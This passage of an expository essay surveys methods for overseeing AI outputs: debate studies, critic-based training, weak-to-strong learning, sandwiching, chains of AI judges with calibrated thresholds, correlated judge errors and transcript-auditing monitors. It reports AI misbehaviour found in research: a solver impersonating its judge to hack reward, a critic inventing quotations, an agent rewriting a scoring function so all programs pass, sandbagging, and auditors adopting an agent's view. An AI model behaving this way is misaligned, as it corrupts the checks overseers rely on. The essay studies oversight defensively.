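For the sorting program, one model would argue that the new code is safe and the other that it isn't. The second model points out what happens when the classifier is slow. The first replies that a nightly check finds every message without a score and sends it to a nurse. The second answers that the check looks for blank scores, but the new code writes a 0. The programmer now only has to read one line of code to see whether the check looks for blanks or zeros. If the second model had been wrong about this, the first could have quoted the same line to show it. But debate doesn't help if neither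 model has noticed the fault, or if the last point in dispute is still too hard for the programmer to judge.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported five experiments with 507 people. They chose scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main experiment, each person picked the more likely of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

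Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, and answered questions. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is real but easy to overrate. People chose between two statements, so if they had only become unsure and guessed, their accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance because the percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people. The study is better evidence that debate can weaken people's mistaken beliefs than that their judgments afterwards are reliable.

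Their more confident verdicts after the debate were more often right. Across the main experiment and another with group discussion, 61.3% of verdicts from people who read debates were right. This rose to 75% for verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and pass the others to an expert, which would be a second round of deferral.

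Majority voting also helped. When Carro and colleagues combined the participants into small groups, their majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further gain. The results with AI judges were mixed.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested debate on disputed statements about COVID-19. People judged the statements more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. The improvement was largest, at 15.2%, for participants with mainstream beliefs, and smaller for sceptics, who had more mistaken beliefs to correct.

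### Training a model against a critic

Carro and colleagues' debaters were not trained to win over these judges. A developer who trains a model on judges' verdicts rewards the model for doing so. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model gets high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge had no answer key and voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received the remaining share. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75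 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training such impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the true answers. Debate thus recovered

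(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45,

or 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and a perfect one. The gain of two points matters less than the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak. On real tasks without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy begins to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Debate worked only with a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was inclined to believe the longer text. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but it also leaves a critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect training by debate to produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers add such limits.

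They also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique is usually enough. Extra rounds seem worthwhile mainly when the judge is very weak or the critic has learned to mislead.

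Mathematics is a favourable case because every problem has one right answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a question involves values or has no clear answer.

### A persuasive helper can mislead

A model that can explain a hidden fault can also argue convincingly that there isn't one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story and chose a culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use slanted rhetoric, such as needless jargon. They did this as often for the true culprit as for an innocent suspect. The rhetoric moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

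The experiment's design partly answers this objection. The other side's speeches stayed the same, so nobody pointed out the rhetoric, as an opponent in a live debate could. Liu and colleagues also kept only the rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict in an earlier check. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of selected rhetoric that goes unanswered. But training led Kenton and colleagues' critic to bluff, so developers can't count on the opponent to be honest either.

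Another proposed remedy is to use several judges. Theoretical work that Carro and colleagues cite suggests that a varied jury could resist manipulation better than one person. The variety is essential because a majority vote can amplify the effect of a trick that works on every judge. Suppose a trick raises each judge's chance of choosing the wrong side from 50% to 58.6%. If five judges are equally open to the trick and decide independently, their majority has a 66% chance of choosing the wrong side.

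Reviewers would still be exposed to persuasion without an opponent in the debate, because a person who rates a model's answer without help already hears one side of the case, from a model whose training rewarded answers that people like. This is a good reason to prefer debate to consultancy, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a plain check of the facts. The safest help points the reviewer to something they can verify without trusting the helper, such as the test with the classifier switched off or the evidence that helped Jain and colleagues' raters.

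### Splitting the task

A reviewer who can't judge a whole output may still be able to judge its parts, much as Jain and colleagues' AI rater checked a sentence claim by claim.

Different reviewers could check whether the sorting program gives every message a score, whether it lists high scores first and whether the nightly check runs. Each part might pass, because the code that writes 0 for a missing score and the code that ranks 0 last both work as intended. The fault is in how they work together, so someone has to ask what the second part does with a message that the first part couldn't score. Splitting a task moves some of the difficulty from answering questions to deciding which ones to ask. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues ran into this problem in their deception tests.

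Small errors also add up. If a task has 100 parts and reviewers judge each one correctly 99% of the time, independently, they judge all 100 correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Splitting a task therefore works best when a mistake in one part shows up in another, or when reviewers can check parts twice.

Two proposals from 2018, which Kenton and colleagues list alongside debate, use splitting to train stronger models. In *iterated amplification*, a person divides a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person uses copies of the improved model and can take on harder questions. If each question divides into ten, the model after three rounds is imitating the result of about 1,000 small answers. The person only has to divide questions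 and combine answers, but mistakes from one round pass into the next.

*Recursive reward modelling* applies the same idea to rating. People first train models on tasks that they can judge unaided, such as writing a test for a short piece of code or summarising what it does. These models then help people rate larger pieces of code, and those ratings are used to train a reward model for the next, more capable system, which can then help with rating too. A person reviewing the 6,000 lines would see test results and summaries from assistants whose work people could check at an earlier stage.

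There is less evidence for splitting than for debate. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' mixed results came from a single round of splitting, so they are little help in judging whether several rounds of training would keep errors under control.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Critiques, debate and splitting are meant to improve the reviewer's labels. Researchers working on *weak-to-strong training* accept that the labels will contain mistakes and study how much a strong model can still learn from them. In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor and training a larger model on its labels. The larger model became more accurate than the small one, though less accurate than it would have been with correct labels.

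A student model can outdo its teacher because it already knows a lot from its earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to perform. Suppose nurses mislabel a random 20% of messages. Because the mistakes follow no pattern, a capable model trained on enough messages can learn the rule behind the correct labels and make far fewer than 20% errors. If the nurses label every headache as routine, the model can learn that just as easily, and more labels will only reinforce the mistake. How well the method works when people supervise much stronger models therefore depends on the kind of mistakes people make, and also on how similar the student is to its teacher.

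Researchers measure success with the same fraction that Kenton and colleagues used for debate. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the same student would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct labels, then training has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 50% of the gap.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines this training with a form of deferral. A classifier estimates the probability that the strong model can already answer a question correctly. The researchers train on the model's own answer when that probability is high and on the weaker supervisor's label otherwise. This avoids replacing a right answer with a worse one. The method requires a classifier that works on unfamiliar questions, and the researchers found that one trained only on science exam questions worked to some degree on other subjects and harder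 questions. The strong model would still be trained on its own confident mistakes.

A developer could try weak-to-strong training on code by having people label short changes they understand, in the hope that the model would apply the same standard to long ones. The developer would then need a way to check whether it did.

### Keeping the experts until the end

Nobody can tell whether a method of oversight worked if nobody can judge the model's output. In 2021, Cotra suggested a way to test such methods that researchers call *sandwiching*, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes its three roles. A non-expert supervises the model but can't do the task or judge the result alone. The model can do the task but may not do what the non-expert wants. An expert can judge the result reliably but takes no part until the end. The method succeeds to the extent that the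 non-expert's supervision gets results as good as the expert's would have.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022. Their participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long texts that they had too little time to read. They did better with the model than either they or the model did alone. Answer keys took the place of the expert. The result showed that researchers could run such tests with existing models, but a multiple-choice question is much easier to supervise than a 6,000-line program.

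Later work made stricter comparisons. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. In one, some participants had to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it freely. In the other, people checked long answers by searching the web, and some also received step-by-step research guidance from GPT-4, the model that had written the answers. Neither kind of structured help gave an overall advantage. These results give reason not to credit a method with gains that people might get from any conversation with a capable model.

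Microsoft's cases would suit a sandwiching test. Generalists could review MAI-DxO's diagnoses with the help of a critique or a debate, and researchers could compare the generalists' verdicts with the published diagnoses. In the hospital study that Microsoft plans, patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones, according to EconoTimes. That will show whether the system or the physicians are right more often, but not whether a physician can catch the system's mistakes.

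Sandwiching works only while someone is better than the model at the task, or while the true answer eventually becomes known. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between a model and its overseers widens, and for sufficiently powerful systems they don't plan to rely on human overseers alone. A method that passes today's tests might fail when the gap is wider.

### Attention and what it can achieve

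Deferral selects the cases that people judge, and critiques, debate and splitting help them judge those cases better. In the fact-checking study, deferral alone gained 1.6 percentage points. When people saw search results and evidence, the gain rose to 3.5 points with the same rule for choosing cases, because their lead over the AI on the deferred sentences grew from 10.8 points to 24. Practice may explain some of the difference.

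Helping reviewers can also change which cases are worth sending to them. Suppose a code change has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, which would cause a loss of 100. Accepting the change unread then has an expected loss of 10. A review takes time worth 1, but an unaided programmer finds only one in ten such faults, so the expected loss with review is 1 + 0.10 × 0.90 × 100 = 10, and the review gains nothing. With a critique, the programmer finds six in ten and the review takes twice as long. The expected loss falls to 2 + 0.10 × 0.40 × 100 = 6, so the change is worth reviewing. A developer who sets the threshold from tests of unaided reviewers would not send this change to a person.

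The extra time matters when reviewers are scarce. Debates like those Carro and colleagues used run up to 600 words and take about two and a half minutes to read. Jain and colleagues' raters needed about that long to check a whole sentence, so showing every reviewer a debate could halve the number of cases they review. When reviewer hours are fixed, a developer should rank cases by how much a review would save per minute, and use debates only when a single critique leaves the reviewer unsure.

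For some outputs, even a reviewer with help will do no better than the model. Deferring these outputs to a reviewer adds a delay and a signature without making the system safer. The developer can still refuse the output in its present form, for example by asking for small changes instead of the 6,000-line one, each with a test that fails if a message loses its score.

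## When the reviewer is another AI model

A developer can send a deferred case to a more capable AI model first, and to a person only if the models can't settle it. The stronger model costs more to run than the first judge, but much less than an expert's time. This arrangement works only if the stronger model is right on cases that the weaker one gets wrong. That is less certain with two AI models than with a classifier and a nurse, because both models may have learned from much the same text.

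### A chain of judges

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested a chain of three AI judges that predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Each pair of answers goes first to Mistral-7B, a small, inexpensive model. If Mistral's confidence reaches a set threshold, its choice is final. Otherwise the pair goes to GPT-3.5, which has its own threshold, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 also falls short. If GPT-4's confidence is too low, the chain *abstains*, meaning it gives no verdict and a person has to decide. The chain applies selective prediction at each of its three steps.

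The models' own confidence was unreliable. On one collection of comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 72% of the time, but its probabilities were far too high, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.217. Asking the model to put a number on its confidence gave almost the same error. Jung and colleagues therefore used *simulated annotators*. They showed the model five earlier choices by one person, asked it to predict that person's choice on the new pair, and repeated this for five people. The model's confidence in an answer is the average probability it gives that answer across the five predictions. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 give a confidence of 0.62.

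This reduced the calibration error to 0.095. Most of the improvement doesn't seem to come from imitating particular people, because the error was only 0.113 when the researchers attached random choices to the examples. Most of it may come from averaging the answers to several different prompts.

### Setting the thresholds with 500 human labels

The researchers set the thresholds with a *calibration set* of 500 pairs for which they already had people's choices. Suppose a developer wants the chain to agree with people on at least 80% of the pairs it decides. For the first judge, the procedure starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the calibration pairs that pass. It then lowers the threshold in small steps as long as the evidence shows that disagreement stays below 20%. Stopping at the first threshold that fails keeps the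 procedure from trying hundreds of thresholds and choosing one that looked good by chance.

A low disagreement rate on the calibration pairs could be luck, so the procedure uses an upper bound, which is the highest true rate at which so few disagreements would occur at least 10% of the time. If a judge disagrees with people on 15 of 100 pairs, the bound is about 20.6%, and the threshold fails. If it disagrees on 30 of 200, the observed rate is the same, but the bound is about 18.8%, and the threshold passes.

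The second judge's threshold depends only on the calibration pairs that the first judge passed on, and the third judge's on those that remain after the second. Each of the three calculations can go wrong by chance, so the procedure divides the allowed 10% risk among them, which makes each bound stricter than in the example. If all three bounds hold, the whole chain meets the target, because its disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates and can't exceed the worst of them. The result is a guarantee of the form

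P(judge agrees with people, given that it decides the case) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here α (0.20) is the disagreement the developer will tolerate, and δ (0.10) is the risk that an unlucky calibration set produces thresholds that are too lenient.

On ChatArena, a collection of real users' questions with two answers each, the chain decided 79.1% of the pairs and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. The two cheaper models made 88.1% of the decisions. When GPT-4 judged all the pairs, it agreed with people on only about 78%. Raising the agreement target to 85% reduced the share of pairs the chain decided from 79.1% to 63.2%.

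The upper bound greatly improved reliability. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% and randomly split the data into calibration pairs and test pairs 1,000 times. Their chain met the target in 91% of the splits. GPT-4 alone met it on the test pairs in only 54% of the splits when they used the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration pairs, with no allowance for chance. It almost never met the target when they set the threshold at 0.85, as if GPT-4's confidence were perfectly calibrated.

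Simulating five annotators takes five calls to the model for every judgment. With only one call, the chain still decided 77.6% of the pairs at the 80% target, at about a fifth of the cost of having GPT-4 judge every pair once. The slightly lower coverage is probably worth accepting for a developer who wants to save money.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The chain still met its 80% target in 91% of splits, and coverage fell to 72.1%. But both sets of answers came from the same collection, so the users and their questions were alike. Training a model on the judges' verdicts can change the cases much more, because it can lead to reward hacking. Thresholds set before training may then be too lenient.

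The standard is what most people prefer, so a chain that meets it can still be wrong. If most people choose a fluent answer that contains a false claim, a judge that agrees with them counts as correct. The ChatArena results use an even weaker standard than majority preference, because the collection has only one person's choice for each pair.

Finally, the guarantee covers the average of all decided cases. The researchers give the example of a developer with a million pairs to judge. At 79.1% coverage, the chain would decide 791,000 of them, and up to 158,000 of those decisions could go against people's preferences without breaking the guarantee. Those disagreements could be concentrated in one subject. A chain that disagrees with people on 60% of medical questions and 18% of other questions still meets the target if only 4% of the questions are medical.

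The three judges are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The method of setting thresholds works with any judge, and a better judge would let the chain decide more cases at the same level of agreement.

### A second opinion during training

Jung and colleagues' chain judges a fixed set of answers. During training, though, a language model keeps writing new ones, and a reward model has to score them quickly. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before judging. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt, and the reward model compares all six possible pairs. If the reward model is too uncertain about a pair, R1 judges that pair instead. Training then favours the answers that did best against the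 other three.

Epistemic uncertainty matters here because even a stronger judge can't add much when two answers are equally good. The measure of it, *u*, is close to 1 when a pair resembles the reward model's training data and higher when the pair is less familiar. The system divides the estimated difference in quality by *u*, which pulls the prediction towards 50%. For example, a difference of 2 gives an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer if *u* is 1, but 81% if *u* is 1.4. The system also sends every pair with a *u* above some limit to R1.

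Xu, Lu and colleagues tested whether choosing pairs this way helped by comparing it with sending R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs. They used two sets of answer pairs where the better answer is known.

| Test | Share of pairs R1 judged | Accuracy with uncertain pairs | Accuracy with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
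| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The abstract describes this as better performance at the same cost, but the table compares equal numbers of calls to R1, and the uncertain pairs took longer. The paper's running times allow a fairer comparison. On RewardBench, sending R1 the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6%, while sending it a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. Choosing the uncertain pairs is still worthwhile, but the gain is smaller for equal time than for equal calls. It falls from 2.5 to 1.5 percentage points on RewardBench, and the largest gain on RM-Bench falls from 4.8 points to roughly two.

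Uncertainty was more useful here than in the studies that used it to choose which comparisons to label for training, where it had no reliable advantage over random selection. R1's verdict replaces the reward model's on the uncertain pair itself, so it helps even if the reward model learns nothing from it. Confident mistakes remain a problem. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, and the reward model alone was right on only 44.9% of them, below the 50% expected from guessing. When R1 judged the most uncertain 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs, accuracy on these harder pairs rose to 65.3%. It would have been 78.9% if R1 had judged everything, so the reward model must have been confidently wrong about many of the pairs that were not sent to R1.

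The effect on the finished chatbots was small. On Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts, a chatbot trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons. This rose to 29.8% when R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs during training, and to 28.5% when it judged about as many random pairs. These differences may be noise, because the win rate fell to 26.5% when R1 judged a random 6.4% of pairs, and using a better judge on a few random pairs shouldn't make a chatbot worse.

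*RewardUQ* compared four other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that none was best across models and datasets. It also found that larger reward models were more overconfident, so a larger model may send fewer of its mistakes for review.

Another approach is to send each case to the judge most likely to be right about it. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, trained a program to choose one reward model from a pool for each comparison, based on the kinds of comparison each had handled well. This resembles learning to defer, with reward models in place of the human expert, and runs only one reward model per comparison. It did better than both the best single reward model and the combined outputs of all of them. Unlike a chain, it can avoid a judge that is confidently wrong, if earlier comparisons have exposed the weakness.

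### Measuring whether two judges share mistakes

A second judge can correct only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both are wrong on 10%.

Counting how often two judges agree is a misleading way to find out which is closer to the truth. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two accurate models will agree on most cases even if their mistakes are unrelated, simply because both are usually right. A fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. An earlier measure on which they build, called error consistency, is

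k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong.

Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases and each gets 100 wrong. They are both wrong on 70 cases and both right on 870, so they agree on 94% of cases. Independent judges with the same accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The chance-adjusted agreement is therefore (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. A value of 0 would mean they share no more mistakes than chance produces, and a value of 1 would mean they always make mistakes on the same cases.

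When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can give different wrong answers, and error consistency counts that as agreement. Goel and colleagues propose a measure, CAPA, that counts only identical answers as agreement. It also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, to distinguish a near tie from a firm choice. Suppose the 1,000 cases are multiple-choice questions with four options, and the judges pick the same wrong option on 40 of the 70 questions that both get wrong. If the calculation treats each choice as certain, observed agreement falls to 91%. Expected agreement is now 81.3%, because independent judges who are both wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. CAPA is then 0.52.

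This has large consequences for a developer who accepts an output when two judges agree and sends it to a person when they disagree. The table assumes 10,000 outputs, yes-or-no verdicts, and two judges that are each wrong on 10% of the outputs.

| Chance-adjusted agreement | Both judges wrong | Outputs sent to people | Wrong verdicts among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,800 | 1.2% |
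| 0.4 | 460 | 1,080 | 5.2% |
| 0.7 | 730 | 540 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |

As the judges' mistakes become more alike, fewer cases go to people and the accepted verdicts get worse. A developer who watched only the disagreement rate would conclude that the system was improving. Zhou and Li's two models agreed on a wrong label for about a quarter of the patients' questions, which shows that shared errors are common in practice.

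Jung and colleagues' guarantee is safer in this respect because it doesn't assume that the judges are independent. It relies on comparing each judge's verdicts with human labels. If GPT-4 repeats Mistral's mistakes, its verdicts disagree with the human labels in the calibration set, so the thresholds rise and the chain abstains more often. Shared mistakes then reduce coverage rather than accuracy, at least while new cases resemble the calibration cases.

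### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges are too generous to models that resemble them. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The 39 models also answered a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had a key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Meta's larger Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was right less often on the multiple-choice version (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

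The pattern went beyond models from the same company. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate judges resemble accurate models, which deserve high marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

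They call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. It may be enough to say that a judge without an answer key has to rely on what it has learned, so it will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. Some public rankings leave out the judge so that it doesn't evaluate itself, but this doesn't solve the problem, because another company's model can have learned the same falsehood.

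Similarity also matters when one model trains another. In tests of weak-to-strong training on 15 language tasks, stronger student models gained more from a weaker supervisor's labels when the two had made different mistakes before training. The students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% on average. Some of this gain came from knowledge the students lacked and the supervisor had. Of the questions the supervisor got right but the students would have got wrong even after training on correct labels, the students learned to answer 42%.

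The least welcome finding is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each was to models from other developers in its group. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports the result with separate data.

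As models improve and their judgments become more similar, a second judge catches a smaller share of the first one's mistakes, though two strong judges can still be better than two weak ones. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of yes-or-no cases and have a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.3, both are wrong on 15.3% of cases, and the second catches about half of the first one's mistakes. If two better judges are each wrong on 10% and have an agreement of 0.7, both are wrong on only 7.3%, but the second catches only about a quarter of the first one's mistakes.

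These results are correlations, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that similarity causes the generous marks would require making a model less like the judge without making it worse, and nobody yet has a good way to do that. The similarity scores also come from multiple-choice questions, while most judging concerns free text. The models are also now old. Similarity may matter less where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a program that can be checked by running tests.

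### Monitors that alert people

Judges of answers decide which response is better. Monitors look for misconduct by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The records are far too long for people to read. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face in which a large group of agents took part. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

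METR warned that its AI reviewers might have made errors that nobody caught. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. A reviewer that accepts the agent's account will also accept the errors in it, so the two models can share mistakes even if they would make different ones on their own.

Hall and Thompson tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, as auditors of agent transcripts that people had labelled for METR. The auditors looked for reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can). In one case of reward hacking, a model that had to write a program changed the scoring function so that every program would pass. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two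 of the strongest models available, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task, so a developer can't assume that the most capable model will agree to review transcripts.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and a second auditor has the same rates as the first.

| Transcripts that people read | Real cases among them | False alarms |
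|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one auditor | 80 | 4,995 |
| Flagged by both, independent mistakes | 64 | 250 |
| Flagged by both, identical mistakes | 80 | 4,995 |
| Flagged by either, independent mistakes | 96 | 9,740 |

If the auditors' mistakes are independent, requiring both to flag a transcript cuts the number to read from 5,075 to 314 but misses another 16 real cases. Reading every transcript that either auditor flags catches most of the cases that one alone would miss, but nearly doubles the reading. If the auditors make identical mistakes, the second adds nothing in either case. Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are not good enough where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. They leave open whether a model is too lenient towards models from its own developer.

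OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a chain of monitors for the company's internal use of its models. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that work on the numbers inside a running model instead of on its text. A model-based reviewer comes next, followed by an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to the findings, with the aim of stepping in before an incident gets worse.

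The order is similar to that of Jung and colleagues' chain, with people at the end, but monitors pass cases on for a different reason. A model that judges answers passes a case on when its confidence is low, whereas a monitor must alert a person even when it is certain that an agent has deleted someone's files.

### The work left for people

Even when every judge in a chain is an AI, somebody has to define a good answer. When Jung and colleagues collected extra human judgments on ChatArena, they instructed annotators to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and to look up facts if they were unsure. They also wrote ten test examples and accepted only people who scored above 80% on them, which left 21 annotators. The researchers' view of a good answer therefore influenced whose preferences counted. With monitors, somebody similarly has to decide what an agent may do without permission.

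People also have to label the calibration set. Five hundred labels are few compared with the million verdicts they might support, but stricter targets need more. To show with 90% confidence that a judge disagrees with people on no more than 1% of the cases it decides, a developer needs at least 230 such cases with no disagreements. For 0.1%, the developer needs about 2,300. Rare cases need their own calibration set. If 1% of messages are emergencies, a random set of 500 contains about five, and a judge could get all five wrong and still meet a target of 80% agreement.

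People have to produce these labels themselves. If the annotators copy their answers from a language model, as many workers on Mechanical Turk seem to do, the guarantee covers agreement with that model rather than with people. The developer also needs new labels when the outputs change, for instance after a round of training.

The third part of the work is judging the cases that remain at the end of the chain, which people may also find hard. Three to five annotators judged each of 600 ChatArena pairs. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority's answer on pairs the chain decided, compared with 82% on pairs where it abstained. The 82% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because with so few annotators, coin flips would have produced 69 to 75%. Many of the undecided pairs may have no better answer, so a developer could record them as ties instead of paying one person to decide.

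Jung and colleagues didn't measure whether people would have judged the remaining cases better than GPT-4. If the cases are difficult rather than matters of taste, the developer has to test this before sending them to anyone. But a person who receives an alert about an agent can be useful without being the better judge, because they can stop the agent, ask the colleague who started it what it was supposed to do, and restore the files from a backup.

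## Checking the cases no person reviews

Deferral sends a case to a person only when there is a warning sign, such as low confidence, high estimated risk or disagreement between judges, so it misses mistakes that come without one.

### A confident mistake

Suppose a woman who is eight months pregnant texts, "Baby not playing since yesterday." She means that the baby has stopped moving, which is an emergency. In the classifier's training messages, "playing" appeared almost entirely in texts from mothers of toddlers, so the classifier labels her text as routine and about child development, with a confidence of 0.96. Only messages with a confidence below 0.75 go to a nurse, so she gets a stock reply about toys instead.

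Active learning based on uncertainty would not select the message for labelling either, so the classifier would never get a label showing what "playing" can mean. If ten more women use the phrase next month, it will probably misclassify all ten messages.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls mistakes made with high confidence *unknown unknowns* and those made with low confidence *known unknowns*. Its example of an unknown unknown is an image classifier that confidently labels a white dog as a cat. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out that such mistakes are especially harmful because people take few precautions when a prediction looks safe. Even a well-calibrated classifier makes them, since it is wrong on about 4% of the messages it scores at 0.96.

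### Why labels on hard cases mismeasure accuracy

A service that has used active learning may already have plenty of labels, but it can't simply use them to measure how well the classifier does on all its messages. Suppose the classifier is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 messages and uncertain about the other 2,000. People label a random 1% of the confident group and 10% of the uncertain group.

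| Group | Messages | Labelled | Mistakes found | Messages each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 8,000 | 80 | 4 | 100 |
| Uncertain | 2,000 | 200 | 80 | 10 |

The classifier was right on 196 of the 280 labelled messages, or 70%. But most of those messages came from the uncertain group, which makes up only a fifth of the traffic. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) describes the same effect, in which favouring difficult examples raises the measured error.

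The test of AIDR-SMS had this flaw because its test set was a fifth of the labelled messages, and the system had favoured uncertain messages for labelling. The system also skipped repeats, so a question that hundreds of people asked might count only once. The AUC of 82% therefore measures performance on mostly novel and often difficult messages. The classifier may have ranked the full 60,000 better, since many of them were presumably easier. But the test set would also have contained few confident mistakes, so the test was a poor way to estimate how common they were.

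One remedy is to weight each label by the inverse of its message's chance of selection. A message with a 1% chance represents 100 messages, and one with a 10% chance represents ten. The estimated number of mistakes in the example is then

4 × 100 + 80 × 10 = 1,200,

which is 12% of the 10,000 messages, so the accuracy is 88%. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) is an early version of this approach. As *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains, the correction works because the program made its selection at random with probabilities it knows.

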